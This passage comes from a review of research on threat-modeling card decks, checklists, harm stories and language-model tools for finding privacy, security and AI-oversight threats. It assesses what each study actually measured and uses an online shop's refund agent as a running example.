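Two categories of cards worked badly. The team couldn't answer the detectability cards, which covered details such as the wording of error messages and the traces that deleted apps leave behind. This is a dilemma for early threat modeling, since a design is easiest to change before anyone has settled such details. The team could return to those cards later, and the researchers thought they were still useful as a reminder. The non-compliance cards were too generic. The diagram showed nothing about legal compliance or data management, so the team recorded a threat for each of the four cards it considered. Almost any team with a similar diagram would have to do the same, so those four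 entries reveal very little about this system. Langthaler and colleagues treated the cards as a list of topics to cover and called for more concrete ones, for example on the GDPR.

The cards' lack of solutions mattered here too. The team's main fix was to combine the households' readings before sending them out. The researchers concluded that finding such measures takes deeper privacy knowledge than the cards provide. A team without a privacy specialist might have recorded the same threat but left the action field blank.

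### Privacy professionals with and without a list

None of the tests described so far compared people who had a deck or list with people who had neither. *UsersFirst in Practice* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did. UsersFirst is a list of 28 ways privacy notices and choices can fail users. One is visually manipulative design, such as a gray switch that looks "off" while an optional cookie is active.

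The 26 participants all had work experience or graduate training in privacy. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work with or without the list, and to study one of two storyboards. One shows a fictional customer using an eyewear shop's app, and the other shows her setting up a smart TV. The participants worked alone and had 80 minutes to record threats. Those without the list could use any other framework they had brought. The answer key had 17 threats for the app and 22 for the TV.

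| Group | People | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewear app, with list | 6 | 60% | 69% |
| Eyewear app, without list | 7 | 30% | 49% |
| Smart TV, with list | 6 | 46% | 65% |
| Smart TV, without list | 7 | 32% | 54% |

The list led to a statistically significant increase in recall for both storyboards but no significant difference in precision, so people found more of the threats in the key with no sign that they made more mistakes. This supports the view that people miss threats because they don't think of them. Without the list, even privacy professionals missed about 70% of the threats in the key, although they had no launch date or reluctant manager to deal with.

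The test favored the list, though. Li and colleagues developed UsersFirst and used it to write the answer key, so the key contained the kinds of problem that the list told people to look for. If someone without the list spotted a real problem of another kind, the researchers noted it but left it out of the main scores, so that person's recall stayed the same and precision fell. People with the list also got a recording form with a row for every type of threat, while the others got an empty table.

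That is still worth knowing, because people can miss threats even when their list includes them, as the STRIDE students did with most of the threats in their own catalog. But UsersFirst would probably have had a smaller advantage with an independent answer key, and we can't tell from this experiment how much smaller.

An earlier pilot by the same group suggests that the wrong list may be worse than none. Some of its 14 privacy students used the unawareness category of LINDDUN PRO, a more thorough version of LINDDUN, to look for problems in notices and choices. They did worse than students with no framework. With so few people this could easily be chance, but a poorly matched list could plausibly distract people from problems they would otherwise notice. A respectable security deck therefore won't necessarily help a team catch oversight failures.

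People experienced in privacy threat modeling tended to study the storyboard first and then check the list for anything they had missed. Less experienced people started with the list and worked through it item by item, which took longer. LINDDUN GO sessions are closer to the item-by-item approach.

### Threat lists for AI systems

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, tested a tool made specifically for AI. In their program, ThreatFinderAI, a user draws the system from a set of ready-made symbols. The program then suggests threats to each part from a library of 96, and the user decides which ones to keep. Four experts had previously worked through a health data platform by hand and identified 44 threats. Seven people with no stated security knowledge then analyzed the same platform with the program, after watching a tutorial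 video.

According to the experts, four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI. The STRIDE result was far worse, but the tasks were very different. The library already contained everything the experts had found, so a user could get perfect recall by accepting every suggestion. If the experts' 44 threats were the only real ones, that user's precision would be 44/96, or about 46%. The researchers don't report how many irrelevant threats people kept, but they say the program should filter its suggestions better. The study also had no group working without the program.

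*PriMod4AI*, a 2026 paper by Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, criticizes PLOT4AI because its questions don't map systematically onto a system's architecture. A LINDDUN GO card names a hotspot, so the team knows which part of the diagram to examine, but with a PLOT4AI question the team may have to work that out. Suppose the shop's team considers whether a human can intervene in the refund agent's work. Somebody might answer "yes" because a clerk can take over a chat, and nobody would check the refund tool, which pays out money with no way for a human to step in.

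This concern seems reasonable, but Savaliya and colleagues raise it in a review of earlier work while introducing their own tool. They didn't test whether teams using PLOT4AI miss more threats. Broad questions also have an advantage when a problem doesn't show on the diagram. A supervisor who gets 300 requests a day and an alarm that goes to a former employee would both appear as ordinary arrows. A team may be more likely to notice these problems if a question prompts it to consider people and their working conditions.

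None of these researchers tested PLOT4AI, or any deck made for AI agents, with users, so their percentages may not carry over to those decks. A team using PLOT4AI might do better than the STRIDE students because each card comes with recommendations, or worse because the deck has so many cards.

### Language models that find the threats

Teams may want to give the whole job to a language model because it doesn't tire partway through a long deck. In one mode of PILLAR, several models discuss LINDDUN threats before another model decides. In two simpler modes, a single model either lists threats straight from a description of the system or considers potential threats one at a time and explains whether each applies. PILLAR then suggests measures against the threats it has kept.

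Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) note in *Auspex* that PILLAR's developers did not formally evaluate it in their 2024 paper. Savaliya and colleagues later ran PILLAR on a face recognition system and a self-driving system, but as a reference for judging their own tool, PriMod4AI. PILLAR suggested threats in all seven LINDDUN categories for every data flow, and a human analyst then removed the irrelevant ones. PriMod4AI flagged between 78% and 85% of the remaining pairs of data flow and category, depending on the system and the language model.

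This figure resembles recall, but it is measured against another program's output. Savaliya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no list of threats from experts. For the threats specific to AI, they instead checked whether two language models agreed. The models agreed on about 78% of possible threats for face recognition and 72% for driving. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because both models received the same instructions and reference material and could make the same mistakes.

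JPMorgan Chase's Auspex had a better test. A user uploads a diagram of a system, and a language model turns it into a written description and then a table of threats. Crossman and colleagues tried it on eight of the bank's real systems. For each system, they recruited an expert who had already modeled its threats by hand. Auspex generated 246 threats, and the experts judged 85 to be false positives, which gives a precision of about 65%. Most of the experts agreed that the tool improved their work, but they were volunteers from the company that built it. Auspex used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, and a current model would probably do better.

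Crossman and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real threats that Auspex found. The experts' handmade threat models differed too much in form for the researchers to use them as answer keys. Auspex might have found nearly every threat the experts had, or it might have produced 30 believable threats per system and missed the worst one. An expert reading a fluent table might not notice the omission.

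Crossman and colleagues say that Auspex takes minutes to do threat modeling that would take weeks or months by hand. They also suggest that people unfamiliar with threat modeling could build on its results. A small company that would otherwise do no threat modeling has little to lose by trying such a tool. But about a third of the threats Auspex lists are false, so somebody has to be able to recognize them, and people usually learn to do that by analyzing systems themselves.

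A team that relies on a model to find threats may also miss errors in its diagram. Suppose the shop's diagram has an arrow from the supervisor to the refund tool for a stop button that the engineers planned but never built. A model given only the diagram will report that the supervisor can stop payments. In a group session, the developer who dropped the button from the schedule might point out that it doesn't exist. The group would then also know why the button matters, which could help someone argue for two more days to build it.

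Neither Crossman and colleagues nor Savaliya and colleagues tested whether people understand or act on a generated list as well as one they made themselves. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible for the team to look for threats first and then compare its list with the model's, much as the experienced UsersFirst participants saved their list for the end. The team would still discuss the threats together, and the model's list could include some that the team missed.

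## Experiments on whether checklists and harm stories change what developers do

The tests of threat finding mostly measured how complete people's lists were. Other experiments compare developers who get a checklist, a code of ethics or a story about harm with developers who get something simpler. These comparisons can help show whether any effect of a card session comes from the cards or from somebody asking the team to stop and look for problems.

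### Asking developers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to do a code review, in which one developer reads another's changes before they go into a product. The change was 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service, and the researchers had planted two flaws in it. If a database error occurred, the code copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. The code also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

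The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group got an ordinary review task that didn't mention security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. One of these groups got no further help, one got a 22-item checklist, and one got a seven-item checklist containing only items relevant to this code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

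| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction only (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

A brief instruction about security was enough to raise detection of the logged password from one developer in 33 to nearly half. Developers who got the instruction, with or without a checklist, found 54% of the flaws they were shown, while the others found 12%, so the instruction multiplied detection by about four and a half. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed developers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

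The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The results for the MD5 flaw are consistent with the short checklist raising detection by as much as 28 percentage points or lowering it by as much as 13. That range includes a 20-point gain, which would make a deck well worth using.

The developers' explanations suggest why a checklist might fail. Among those who had a checklist and still missed the MD5 flaw, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Asking whether the code uses strong cryptography won't help someone who wrongly believes it does. A few developers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

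Developers without the security instruction often missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Three said that spotting the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Part of the benefit of a card session may therefore be that it makes finding threats everyone's job for two hours. A team could get that part of the benefit without cards, by scheduling a meeting to discuss what could go wrong.

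The UsersFirst experiment with privacy professionals had a different result. Everyone knew that the task was to find threats, and people with the list still found more of them. The answer key favored the list, which may explain some of the difference. The tasks also required different knowledge. Most developers have some idea of what a security flaw looks like, but far fewer could name many of the ways a privacy notice can fail. Oversight failures are probably more like the privacy case, because few developers have learned to spot them. Telling developers to think about oversight might therefore help less than telling them to think about security, and the cards might add more.

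In 2008, Les Hatton also reported no evidence that checklists significantly improved code inspections, based on 308 inspections that industrial engineers carried out over three years. Individual engineers found about 53% of the faults on average, and the number they found per hour varied by a factor of ten. When people differ this much, the effect of a checklist is hard to detect, and the choice of inspector may matter more than the choice of checklist. The student STRIDE teams varied in much the same way. However, Hatton's engineers were inspecting finished code, while a card deck is meant for a design that the team can still change.

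### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

Sometimes a developer already sees the problem and has to choose what to do about it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written code of ethics affects that choice. The ACM, a professional society for computing, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

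The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They imagined joining a company as its lead developer. In each of 11 situations, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. About half read a short version of the ACM code and had a link to the full text. The rest read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

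The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software kept a car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had read the code, 21 were willing to create software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't read it.

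The comparison group had also read a sentence about ethics, so, as in the code review, a longer text did no detectably better than a general reminder. The experiment can't show whether the reminder itself helped, because everyone got one. It could also have missed moderate effects. When the situation was about collecting user data, 28% of the students who had read the code and 44% of the others chose the same option, but with groups this small the 16-point gap could easily be chance. People's answers about an imaginary company may also differ from what they would do under a real manager's deadline.

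Even so, deck designers have reason to avoid cards that only state principles, because a developer can agree that software should avoid harm without connecting that principle to their current work.

McNamara and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a comparison they made afterward. When participants could mention news stories that the situations reminded them of, 19 students named the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. The researchers didn't control which students knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may simply be more cautious. But a specific case in which a company paid billions of dollars may also affect people in a way that a principle doesn't.

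### An experiment with sticky stories

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tested stories directly. RAI is responsible AI, the work of preventing ethical and social harms from AI systems. After watching data scientists at a partner organization dismiss this work as irrelevant to their projects, the researchers wanted to reach non-champions, practitioners with no prior motivation or formal role to do it. They thought non-champions had seen so many headlines about biased hiring and policing software that similar examples no longer had much effect.

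They therefore wrote a program that generates "sticky stories", which are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the user's system. In one story, a company uses AI to decide which elevators to repair first. Because hardly anyone uses the accessibility elevator, the system keeps postponing its maintenance. The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting, and the one employee who depends on it is stuck inside for hours.

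To produce such a story, the program first has a language model list people the system could affect, including some the team would probably overlook. It pairs these people with several types of harm and writes a story for each pairing. It then asks the model for less predictable versions, selects a varied set, makes the stories more concrete and severe, and picks the two with the greatest harm. The ordinary stories used for comparison came from a single prompt to the same model and were about the same length.

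The researchers checked 240 stories, using a language model as the main judge. It rated 78% of the sticky stories surprising and 99% severe, compared with 35% and 68% of the ordinary ones. Slightly fewer sticky stories were relevant (89% compared with 98%), because some were too dramatic to relate to easily.

Recruiting non-champions is difficult because people who find responsible AI boring don't volunteer for studies about it. Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general, got 291 responses, and screened out people who showed a strong interest in responsible AI. They got usable data from 29 practitioners and later classed five of them as champions. This is an advantage over studies whose volunteers already care about the subject.

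Each participant brought a real project and filled in part of Microsoft's impact assessment for it. The form has questions about which people a system could affect, which demographic groups need attention, and how the harm would happen. One task was about the unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other was about outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups. Participants did the tasks in random order, thinking aloud to a researcher. Everyone did their first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to see either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones. The published averages imply that 13 people saw ordinary stories and 16 saw sticky ones.

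| Group and task | Minutes spent | Harms listed | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-story group, no stories yet | 7.5 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary-story group, with stories | 8.3 | 1.31 | 0.31 new |
| Sticky-story group, no stories yet | 5.4 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| Sticky-story group, with stories | 16.6 | 2.31 | 1.38 new |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones, and three times as long as they had spent on the first task. The paper's introduction gives the difference as tenfold, which doesn't match these averages. Extra reading can't account for much of the difference between the groups, since their stories were of similar length and two stories of about 175 words each take roughly two minutes to read. But participants could ask for more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes working through five.

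The extra time produced about one more harm per person. Nahar and colleagues paid more attention to variety, because someone can list the same harm repeatedly in different words. They sorted the harms into categories taken from work on AHA!, an earlier tool that uses language models to generate examples of harm to particular stakeholders. On the second task, the sticky-story group added about four and a half times as many new categories as the ordinary-story group.

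### How far to trust the comparison

The task without stories always came first, so the experiment can't show how much stories add to a blank form. By the second task, participants had learned how the form worked and had spent several minutes thinking about their system, which might have helped them. They might also have been tired or bored. The researchers could have measured these effects with a third group that did both tasks without stories. The comparison between sticky and ordinary stories is sounder, because both groups did the tasks in the same order.

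The two groups also differed by chance at the start. Before anyone saw a story, the sticky-story group had spent less time on the task (5.4 minutes against 7.5) and listed fewer categories, so it had more left to add. Over both tasks together, the sticky-story group listed about 2.2 categories per person and the ordinary-story group about 1.5. That is roughly 40% more, which is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than four and a half times. The differences in time and new categories remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the first task, so the unequal start probably doesn't explain them entirely.

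A longer and more varied list of harms isn't necessarily better. The researchers counted and classified the harms but didn't rate how likely or serious they were, so the experiment has no measure comparable to precision. This matters because the program picks stories for their severity, and a team could spend half an hour on a dramatic accident that will never happen. Thinking aloud may also have increased the time recorded, because a surprising story gives people more to talk about.

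The researchers also looked in the transcripts for signs of critical reflection. The most common was surprise or enthusiasm, which 17 participants expressed, 15 of them in the sticky-story group. Sticky stories were designed to be surprising, so a more informative result is that only participants in that group questioned their own assumptions or considered the problem from several people's points of view.

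One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that he didn't really believe in responsible AI. He spent two minutes on the first task and recorded no harms. He also called the sticky stories implausible, but while arguing against them he acknowledged that his system could be biased toward code written by English speakers. In the other group, a participant asked whether she could just copy and paste the most relevant story into the form.

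This suggests that a card deck's examples should be about the team's own system. Early users of LINDDUN GO valued its examples, but printed cards can't be tailored to what each team is building. A card about oversight might say that a customer could obtain unjustified refunds. A sticky version for the online shop could describe a Saturday in December when a group of fraudsters learns that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a ruined wedding present. The supervisor has the weekend off and doesn't read the log until Monday. Developers may find it harder to say "yes, we have oversight" after reading that, because the fraud in the story succeeds even though there is a supervisor.

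### What participants reported two months later

Nahar and colleagues also surveyed 25 of the 29 participants two months after the session to ask whether they had done anything as a result. The other four had taken part too recently. Nine people answered, of whom six had seen sticky stories and three had seen ordinary ones.

All six people from the sticky-story group described changes. One was recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, another had introduced safety checks on data before using it to train models, and a third had adopted stricter standards for labeling data. Of the three people from the ordinary-story group, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not acted on them.

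These answers are the experiment's closest measure of changes in products, but they are weak evidence. Ten of the 16 people who saw sticky stories either didn't reply or had not yet received the survey, and people who had done something were probably more likely to reply. The survey asked directly whether they had acted on the session, so some may have said yes to be polite. Nobody inspected their systems. Some might have improved their data checks anyway, since that is a normal part of the job. One participant said his team had updated its terms and conditions to describe safeguards for stakeholders, but the team could have added new safeguards or only changed the description.

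The follow-up helps answer the skeptics on one point. If these reports are accurate, some developers had enough time and authority to act once they took a problem seriously. Six people are too few to tell how common such developers are.

### Tools that suggest harms while people work

Several research groups have built software that points out possible harms while people are designing an AI product. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who make prototypes by writing prompts for a language model. The tool shows them news reports of related AI incidents and a branching diagram of possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms to those people. A language model generates the diagram, and the user can edit it.

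In the experiment, 42 people at Google first spent up to ten minutes listing ways an email summarizer could harm people. They then worked on a different AI feature with the full tool, a lighter version of it, or a written guide, with 14 people using each. Finally, they worked without help again, on an article summarizer. The guide combined Microsoft's Harm Modeling questions with a list of 20 harm categories, so it was the aid most like an ordinary questionnaire.

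People listed an average of 2.4 more harms after using the full tool than they had at the start, and 3 more after using the lighter version. After using the guide, they listed an average of 0.14 fewer, which is essentially no change. Some users of the guide said it gave them a "mental checklist", but this didn't help them list more harms a few minutes later. The researchers suspected that the guide had tired a few people.

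This design has an advantage over most tests of card decks because it measures what people can do once the aid is removed. If a deck teaches developers to notice threats, they might notice them during everyday work without holding another session. However, the experiment tested people only minutes after training, and on a very similar product.

Seven people with experience in responsible AI then rated the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which aid had produced them. Neither rating changed significantly, and *Farsight* concludes that quality stayed the same while quantity rose. But the raters barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could have hidden a noticeable improvement or decline in the quality of the harms.

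Some participants suggested fixes without being asked. Two said that if a website used a toxic-message detector to remove posts, people should review the detector's decisions, which is a sensible answer to an oversight problem. Another wondered whether the feature was worth developing at all. The participants were commenting on an exercise and didn't have to persuade a colleague or build anything.

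In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided 18 practitioners into six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for three set scenarios adapted from real AI incidents. The manager and designer then separately reviewed the plans for design choices that could lead to harm.

Every team used three methods in varying order. With the ordinary method, the developer wrote a plan in Google Docs and the reviewers used the Harm Modeling framework. With a light version of the researchers' tool, the developer described the plan in blocks, one for each stage of AI development, and the reviewers got checklist questions about each stage. The full version added personas, imaginary people affected by the product, and used a language model to simulate their reactions.

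Reviewers found an average of 1.9 problematic choices with the ordinary method, 3.7 with the light version and 5.6 with the full one. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced each harm, rated the harms found with either version of the tool as more likely to occur. Severity didn't differ significantly.

The light version also changed the plan that people reviewed, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the code review experiment, in which checklists added nothing. Reviewers complained about jargon and inconsistent structure in the Google Docs plans but not in the blocks. The improvement could have come from the questions, the clearer plan, or both. If the plan was responsible, a team might gain as much from spending another half hour on its data flow diagram as from buying a better deck.

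The effect of the personas is easier to assess because the two versions of the tool were otherwise the same. The personas led reviewers to find about two more problems each. Like sticky stories, personas give the reviewer a particular person to think about. Some participants reasonably worried that the stakeholders a language model imagines might not resemble real ones.

The teams in this experiment differed from real teams because their members had never met, worked in separate one-hour sessions, and didn't discuss the harms with each other. The developers also didn't revise their plans in response to the reviews, although the researchers' example of how to use the tool includes that step. A second round of planning would have shown whether identifying more problems led to more fixes.

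*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes the newest of these tools. The researchers collected 2,034 reports of AI incidents and trained a program to find the ones most relevant to a new product. The tool also shows users invented scenarios, risk ratings and suggestions for reducing each risk. In the study, 21 graduate students and researchers picked or invented a product and drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks, which they could revise after using the tool. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, clarity and feasibility.

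People who spend an hour or more on a plan and then revise it usually think it has improved, so the participants' reports of improvement are unsurprising. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time with a blank page or a list of questions, and no outsider graded the plans. Tang and colleagues also report that their program beat a simpler one in 86% of comparisons, but a language model made those comparisons by judging which incident was more relevant. The figure doesn't measure how well people assessed risks. One participant, who had first rated risks by gut feeling, found that the incident reports gave her a way to justify her ratings. Her comment suggests that the reports could also help later in the process, when a developer has to convince a manager.

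### Which of the six steps the experiments measured

In all of these studies except Hatton's analysis of past inspections, the researchers gave participants the question or aid. In most of them, the task also required participants to write down what they found. A written list is therefore evidence that people recognized a threat, but it can't show whether a busy team would have raised the subject or kept a record on its own.

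| Study | Outcome measured | Furthest step with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Planted flaws found in a review | Recognition |
| Hatton | Faults found in inspections | Recognition |
| McNamara and colleagues | Choices in invented situations | Decision, but only hypothetical |
| Nahar and colleagues, session | Time spent and harms listed | Recognition |
| Nahar and colleagues, follow-up | Changes reported by participants | Changed system, but only in the words of a few people |
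| *Farsight* | Harms listed with and without the tool | Recognition |
| Wu and colleagues | Problematic choices found in a plan | Recognition |
| Tang and colleagues | Participants' ratings of their own plans | Perceived recognition |

Many experiments measure only whether participants recognize harms, because researchers can do that in an hour. Finding out whether a company changes its product takes months, and by then many other things have affected the result. But an experiment can measure more than recognition in a single task if participants have to build something.

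Braz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 40 computer science students wrote code for storing passwords. Half got a task description that didn't mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other 20 were told to produce a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved at least some security. Braz and colleagues also cite a similar study of freelance developers, which also found that asking for security helped. The researchers could look at the code itself, so these results are evidence of the fifth step, a changed system.

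Braz and colleagues also mention an analysis of security flaws reported by outside hackers, which found that a new flaw was 2.92 times as likely when developers had not followed a security checklist. This comes closer to measuring harm than the other evidence in this section. However, nobody assigned the developers to use the checklist, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

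In the password studies, the person who set the task told students that security was part of it, so they knew to think about security and to spend time on it. A card about refund limits gives a developer the idea but doesn't change the launch date or the list of required features. If the product manager adds "hold refunds above $200 for approval" to that list, the developer has a reason to build it before launch. A useful next experiment would be to give some developers the card, some the requirement and some both, and then inspect what they built.

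## Teams observed using card decks on their own projects

Real projects have customers, deadlines and required features, which most experiments on developers leave out. Researchers who follow a team on a real project can see whether anyone is still working on a threat a month after someone identified it. Few researchers have done this, and the best evidence that changes followed comes from a study that used worksheets, not cards.

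### Elevation of Privilege in student projects

By 2018, anecdotal evidence suggested that few development projects used Elevation of Privilege. Tøndel, Oyetoyan and colleagues studied several agile projects at a university to learn why (*Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game*, 2018). In agile development, a team builds software in short rounds and decides before each round what to work on next.

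The game helped participants discuss and learn about software security, but its impact on development seemed limited. Tøndel and colleagues also found three obstacles to people accepting the game: its dynamics, hints on the cards that weren't relevant enough, and the time it took to play.

These obstacles probably make each other worse. Players have to follow suit, so the team may discuss a minor threat while a more important one stays in somebody's hand. A team building a simple app could spend several minutes working out that a card doesn't apply, leaving less time for one that does.

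A limited impact on development could mean either that the teams ignored the threats they found or that their software had few security problems worth fixing. Some of the same researchers faced this ambiguity when they studied a different game.

### Protection Poker and projects with little to protect

In *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019) studied Protection Poker, the game that gave Shostack the idea for his own. Its cards show numbers instead of threats. Before each round of work, the team takes a planned feature and lists the assets it involves, meaning anything of value that needs protection. Everyone plays a card to estimate each asset's value. If the numbers differ, the players explain their reasons and vote again. They then vote on the feature's exposure, which is how easy it would make an attack. To calculate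 the feature's risk, they add up its asset values and multiply the total by its exposure.

For example, the online shop's team might value the order database at 40 and the payment account at 90, and give automatic refunds an exposure of 80. The risk score would be (40 + 90) × 80 = 10,400. A feature that only looks up orders might use just the database and have an exposure of 50, so it would score 2,000. From these scores, the team would know to focus its security work on refunds, but not what to build.

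Six teams of fourth-year students in Norway, 34 people in all, used the game while building software for outside customers over about three months. Each team played for 50 to 70 minutes with a researcher's help, and the researchers encouraged it to continue on its own. Five teams covered one to three features in that time. The sixth was writing an algorithm and couldn't come up with features to play on.

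The students found the discussions useful and said they had learned about security, but they reported that the results didn't directly influence development. However, four of the six projects had few security concerns, and the two teams with obvious concerns sent only one person between them to the group interviews near the end of the course. The students who reported no direct influence were therefore mostly people with little to fix. A deck about oversight will likewise do little for a team whose software never takes an action that anyone would need to stop.

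The results were better in an American course on software security, where 16 student teams wrote new requirements for an electronic health record system and played Protection Poker on them. The 46 students who completed a survey rated improved security as a main benefit, and some wrote that the game had led to modified requirements. Most studies of these games don't report even this kind of change to a plan. But a requirement is only a few lines of text, and the students didn't have to persuade a customer to pay for the work.

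Tøndel and colleagues also introduced the game at software companies, where some developers played it on features their own teams planned to work on. These sessions were the most realistic in the study, but the researchers didn't examine whether the software changed afterward.

### What happens to a threat after the meeting

Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018) studied threat modeling with STRIDE in five agile projects at one company. They identified 21 challenges, which Tøndel and colleagues summarize. The teams found it hard to hold effective meetings with clear results they could act on, follow up on those results, and give security enough priority. Another challenge was a false sense of security.

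Türpe and Poller, whose work Tøndel and colleagues cite, explain why follow-up is difficult in Scrum, a common form of agile development. A team can handle security problems as bugs as they turn up, but this rarely improves security substantially. It can make security part of its general standard for finished work, but security is difficult to verify. Or it can add specific security features to the backlog, where they compete with features customers have requested.

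In the refund example, "hold refunds above $200" might be in the backlog beside a request for gift wrapping. The product owner, who sets priorities on behalf of the business, would decide which to build first. Reviews of agile projects report that product owners are often overworked and lack knowledge of qualities such as security. A developer who learned about the threat in a card session could explain it to the product owner, but somebody has to do so when the team is choosing its work.

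A team can at least make this easier by playing on its own system. In *Putting Security on the Table*, Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2022) had nine people play Elevation of Privilege online, using an invented system. The findings suggest using a product the players work on instead, because they could then record the problems directly and their managers would find the session more valuable. The researchers planned a questionnaire for a month or two later but didn't send it in this small trial. It would mostly have measured participants' confidence in their security skills, so it couldn't have shown whether anyone changed any software.

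Companies do find flaws with these decks. Agile Stationery's *Identifying Hidden Threats with the Elevation of Privilege Game* retells a case that Mark Vinkovits presented at a security conference, in which the game led to a notable discovery about a component that distributes files across a network. Agile Stationery sells the deck, though, so it has no reason to publicize sessions that found nothing. Wuyts's early trial of LINDDUN GO has a different limitation, because its reported findings are about usability.

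### Worksheets at New York City's cyber command

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues from the University of Maryland and partner organizations followed the results of threat modeling for much longer. They taught it to staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In 2017, 25 people, or 37% of the organization's staff, completed the study. None had applied a threat modeling method before.

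They learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from 19th-century military strategy. A person states an objective, lists the assets that support it and picks the one all the others depend on, which is the center of gravity. The person then works out what that asset does and what it needs in order to do it. For each need, the person asks what would stop it from working and what could take advantage of that. Finally, the person plans defensive measures.

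For the shop, the center of gravity might be the refund tool. It pays customers, and it needs accurate requests from the agent to pay them correctly. A persuasive customer could get the agent to send inaccurate ones, so the plan might include a payment limit.

Participants attended a one-hour class, where they practiced the method on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online business. Each then spent up to an hour applying it to their own job, with worksheets, a whiteboard and an interviewer who repeated their answers back but added no ideas. They took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan.

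Participants worked from worksheets of general questions, which didn't suggest particular attacks, so they had to think of the threats themselves. They didn't draw cards, score points or take turns. The study is therefore better evidence about structured questions than about decks.

The 25 plans contained 147 measures. Participants considered 33% of the measures new and another 31% improvements to existing defenses. They thought the city had already implemented the rest well enough. Stevens and colleagues combine the first two groups when they describe 64% of the measures as new and unimplemented.

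Two senior leaders of the organization, who had also learned the method, then judged the plans. They thought that 24 of the 25 would address the threats they identified, but that only 16 were detailed enough to implement immediately. One of the vaguer plans included the item "Better change control," without specifying what to improve.

### What the city changed and what the changes stopped

Within a week of finishing their sessions, six participants had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities. They used it to organize the work into two-week periods and to show senior leaders their progress. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants reported implementing at least one of their measures. By 120 days, the organization had acted on participants' plans in eight areas, and the researchers used its records to measure results in three of them.

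| Measure | Scale | Result within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| A second login step in addition to a password | 80 accounts | Stopped attackers from taking over 5 privileged accounts |
| Sensors that watch computers for suspicious activity | 1,331 sensors | Identified 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A trial program inviting outside researchers to look for flaws | 17 researchers for 24 hours | Found 3 unknown flaws in a web server, which the city fixed |

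No other study of teams at work comes this close to showing a reduction in harm, the last of the six steps from question to change. The five accounts are the most convincing result, because the attackers failed at a second login step that those accounts didn't have before the study. Failing there suggests that the attackers already had the passwords. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The organization's lead engineer for the sensors said that any of them could have led to a successful attack or a loss of service, but some would probably have failed anyway.

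It is less certain that threat modeling caused the changes. The study had no control group because the researchers were working in a live organization whose leaders wanted to limit the time staff spent away from their duties. The researchers also considered 25 people, many with different jobs, too few to compare several methods. A control group could have helped separate the effects of threat modeling from those of other changes in the organization. Midway through the study, the new Cyber Command absorbed the city's cybersecurity division, where the participants worked. New leaders often want to show quick improvements, so the city might have bought sensors and tightened its logins that year even without the threat-modeling worksheets.

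The participants were also volunteers, and they knew the organization would apply the findings directly to its defenses. Someone who worked at Cyber Command co-wrote the study. These conditions made the plans unusually likely to get attention.

Seven participants independently recommended a second login step, which is standard security advice that engineers with years of security experience had very likely heard before. Thirteen of the 25 participants said that the method hadn't shown them anything new, and seven of these called it a restructured version of defensive ideas they already used. Participants also reported that they could better explain the importance of threats to their leaders.

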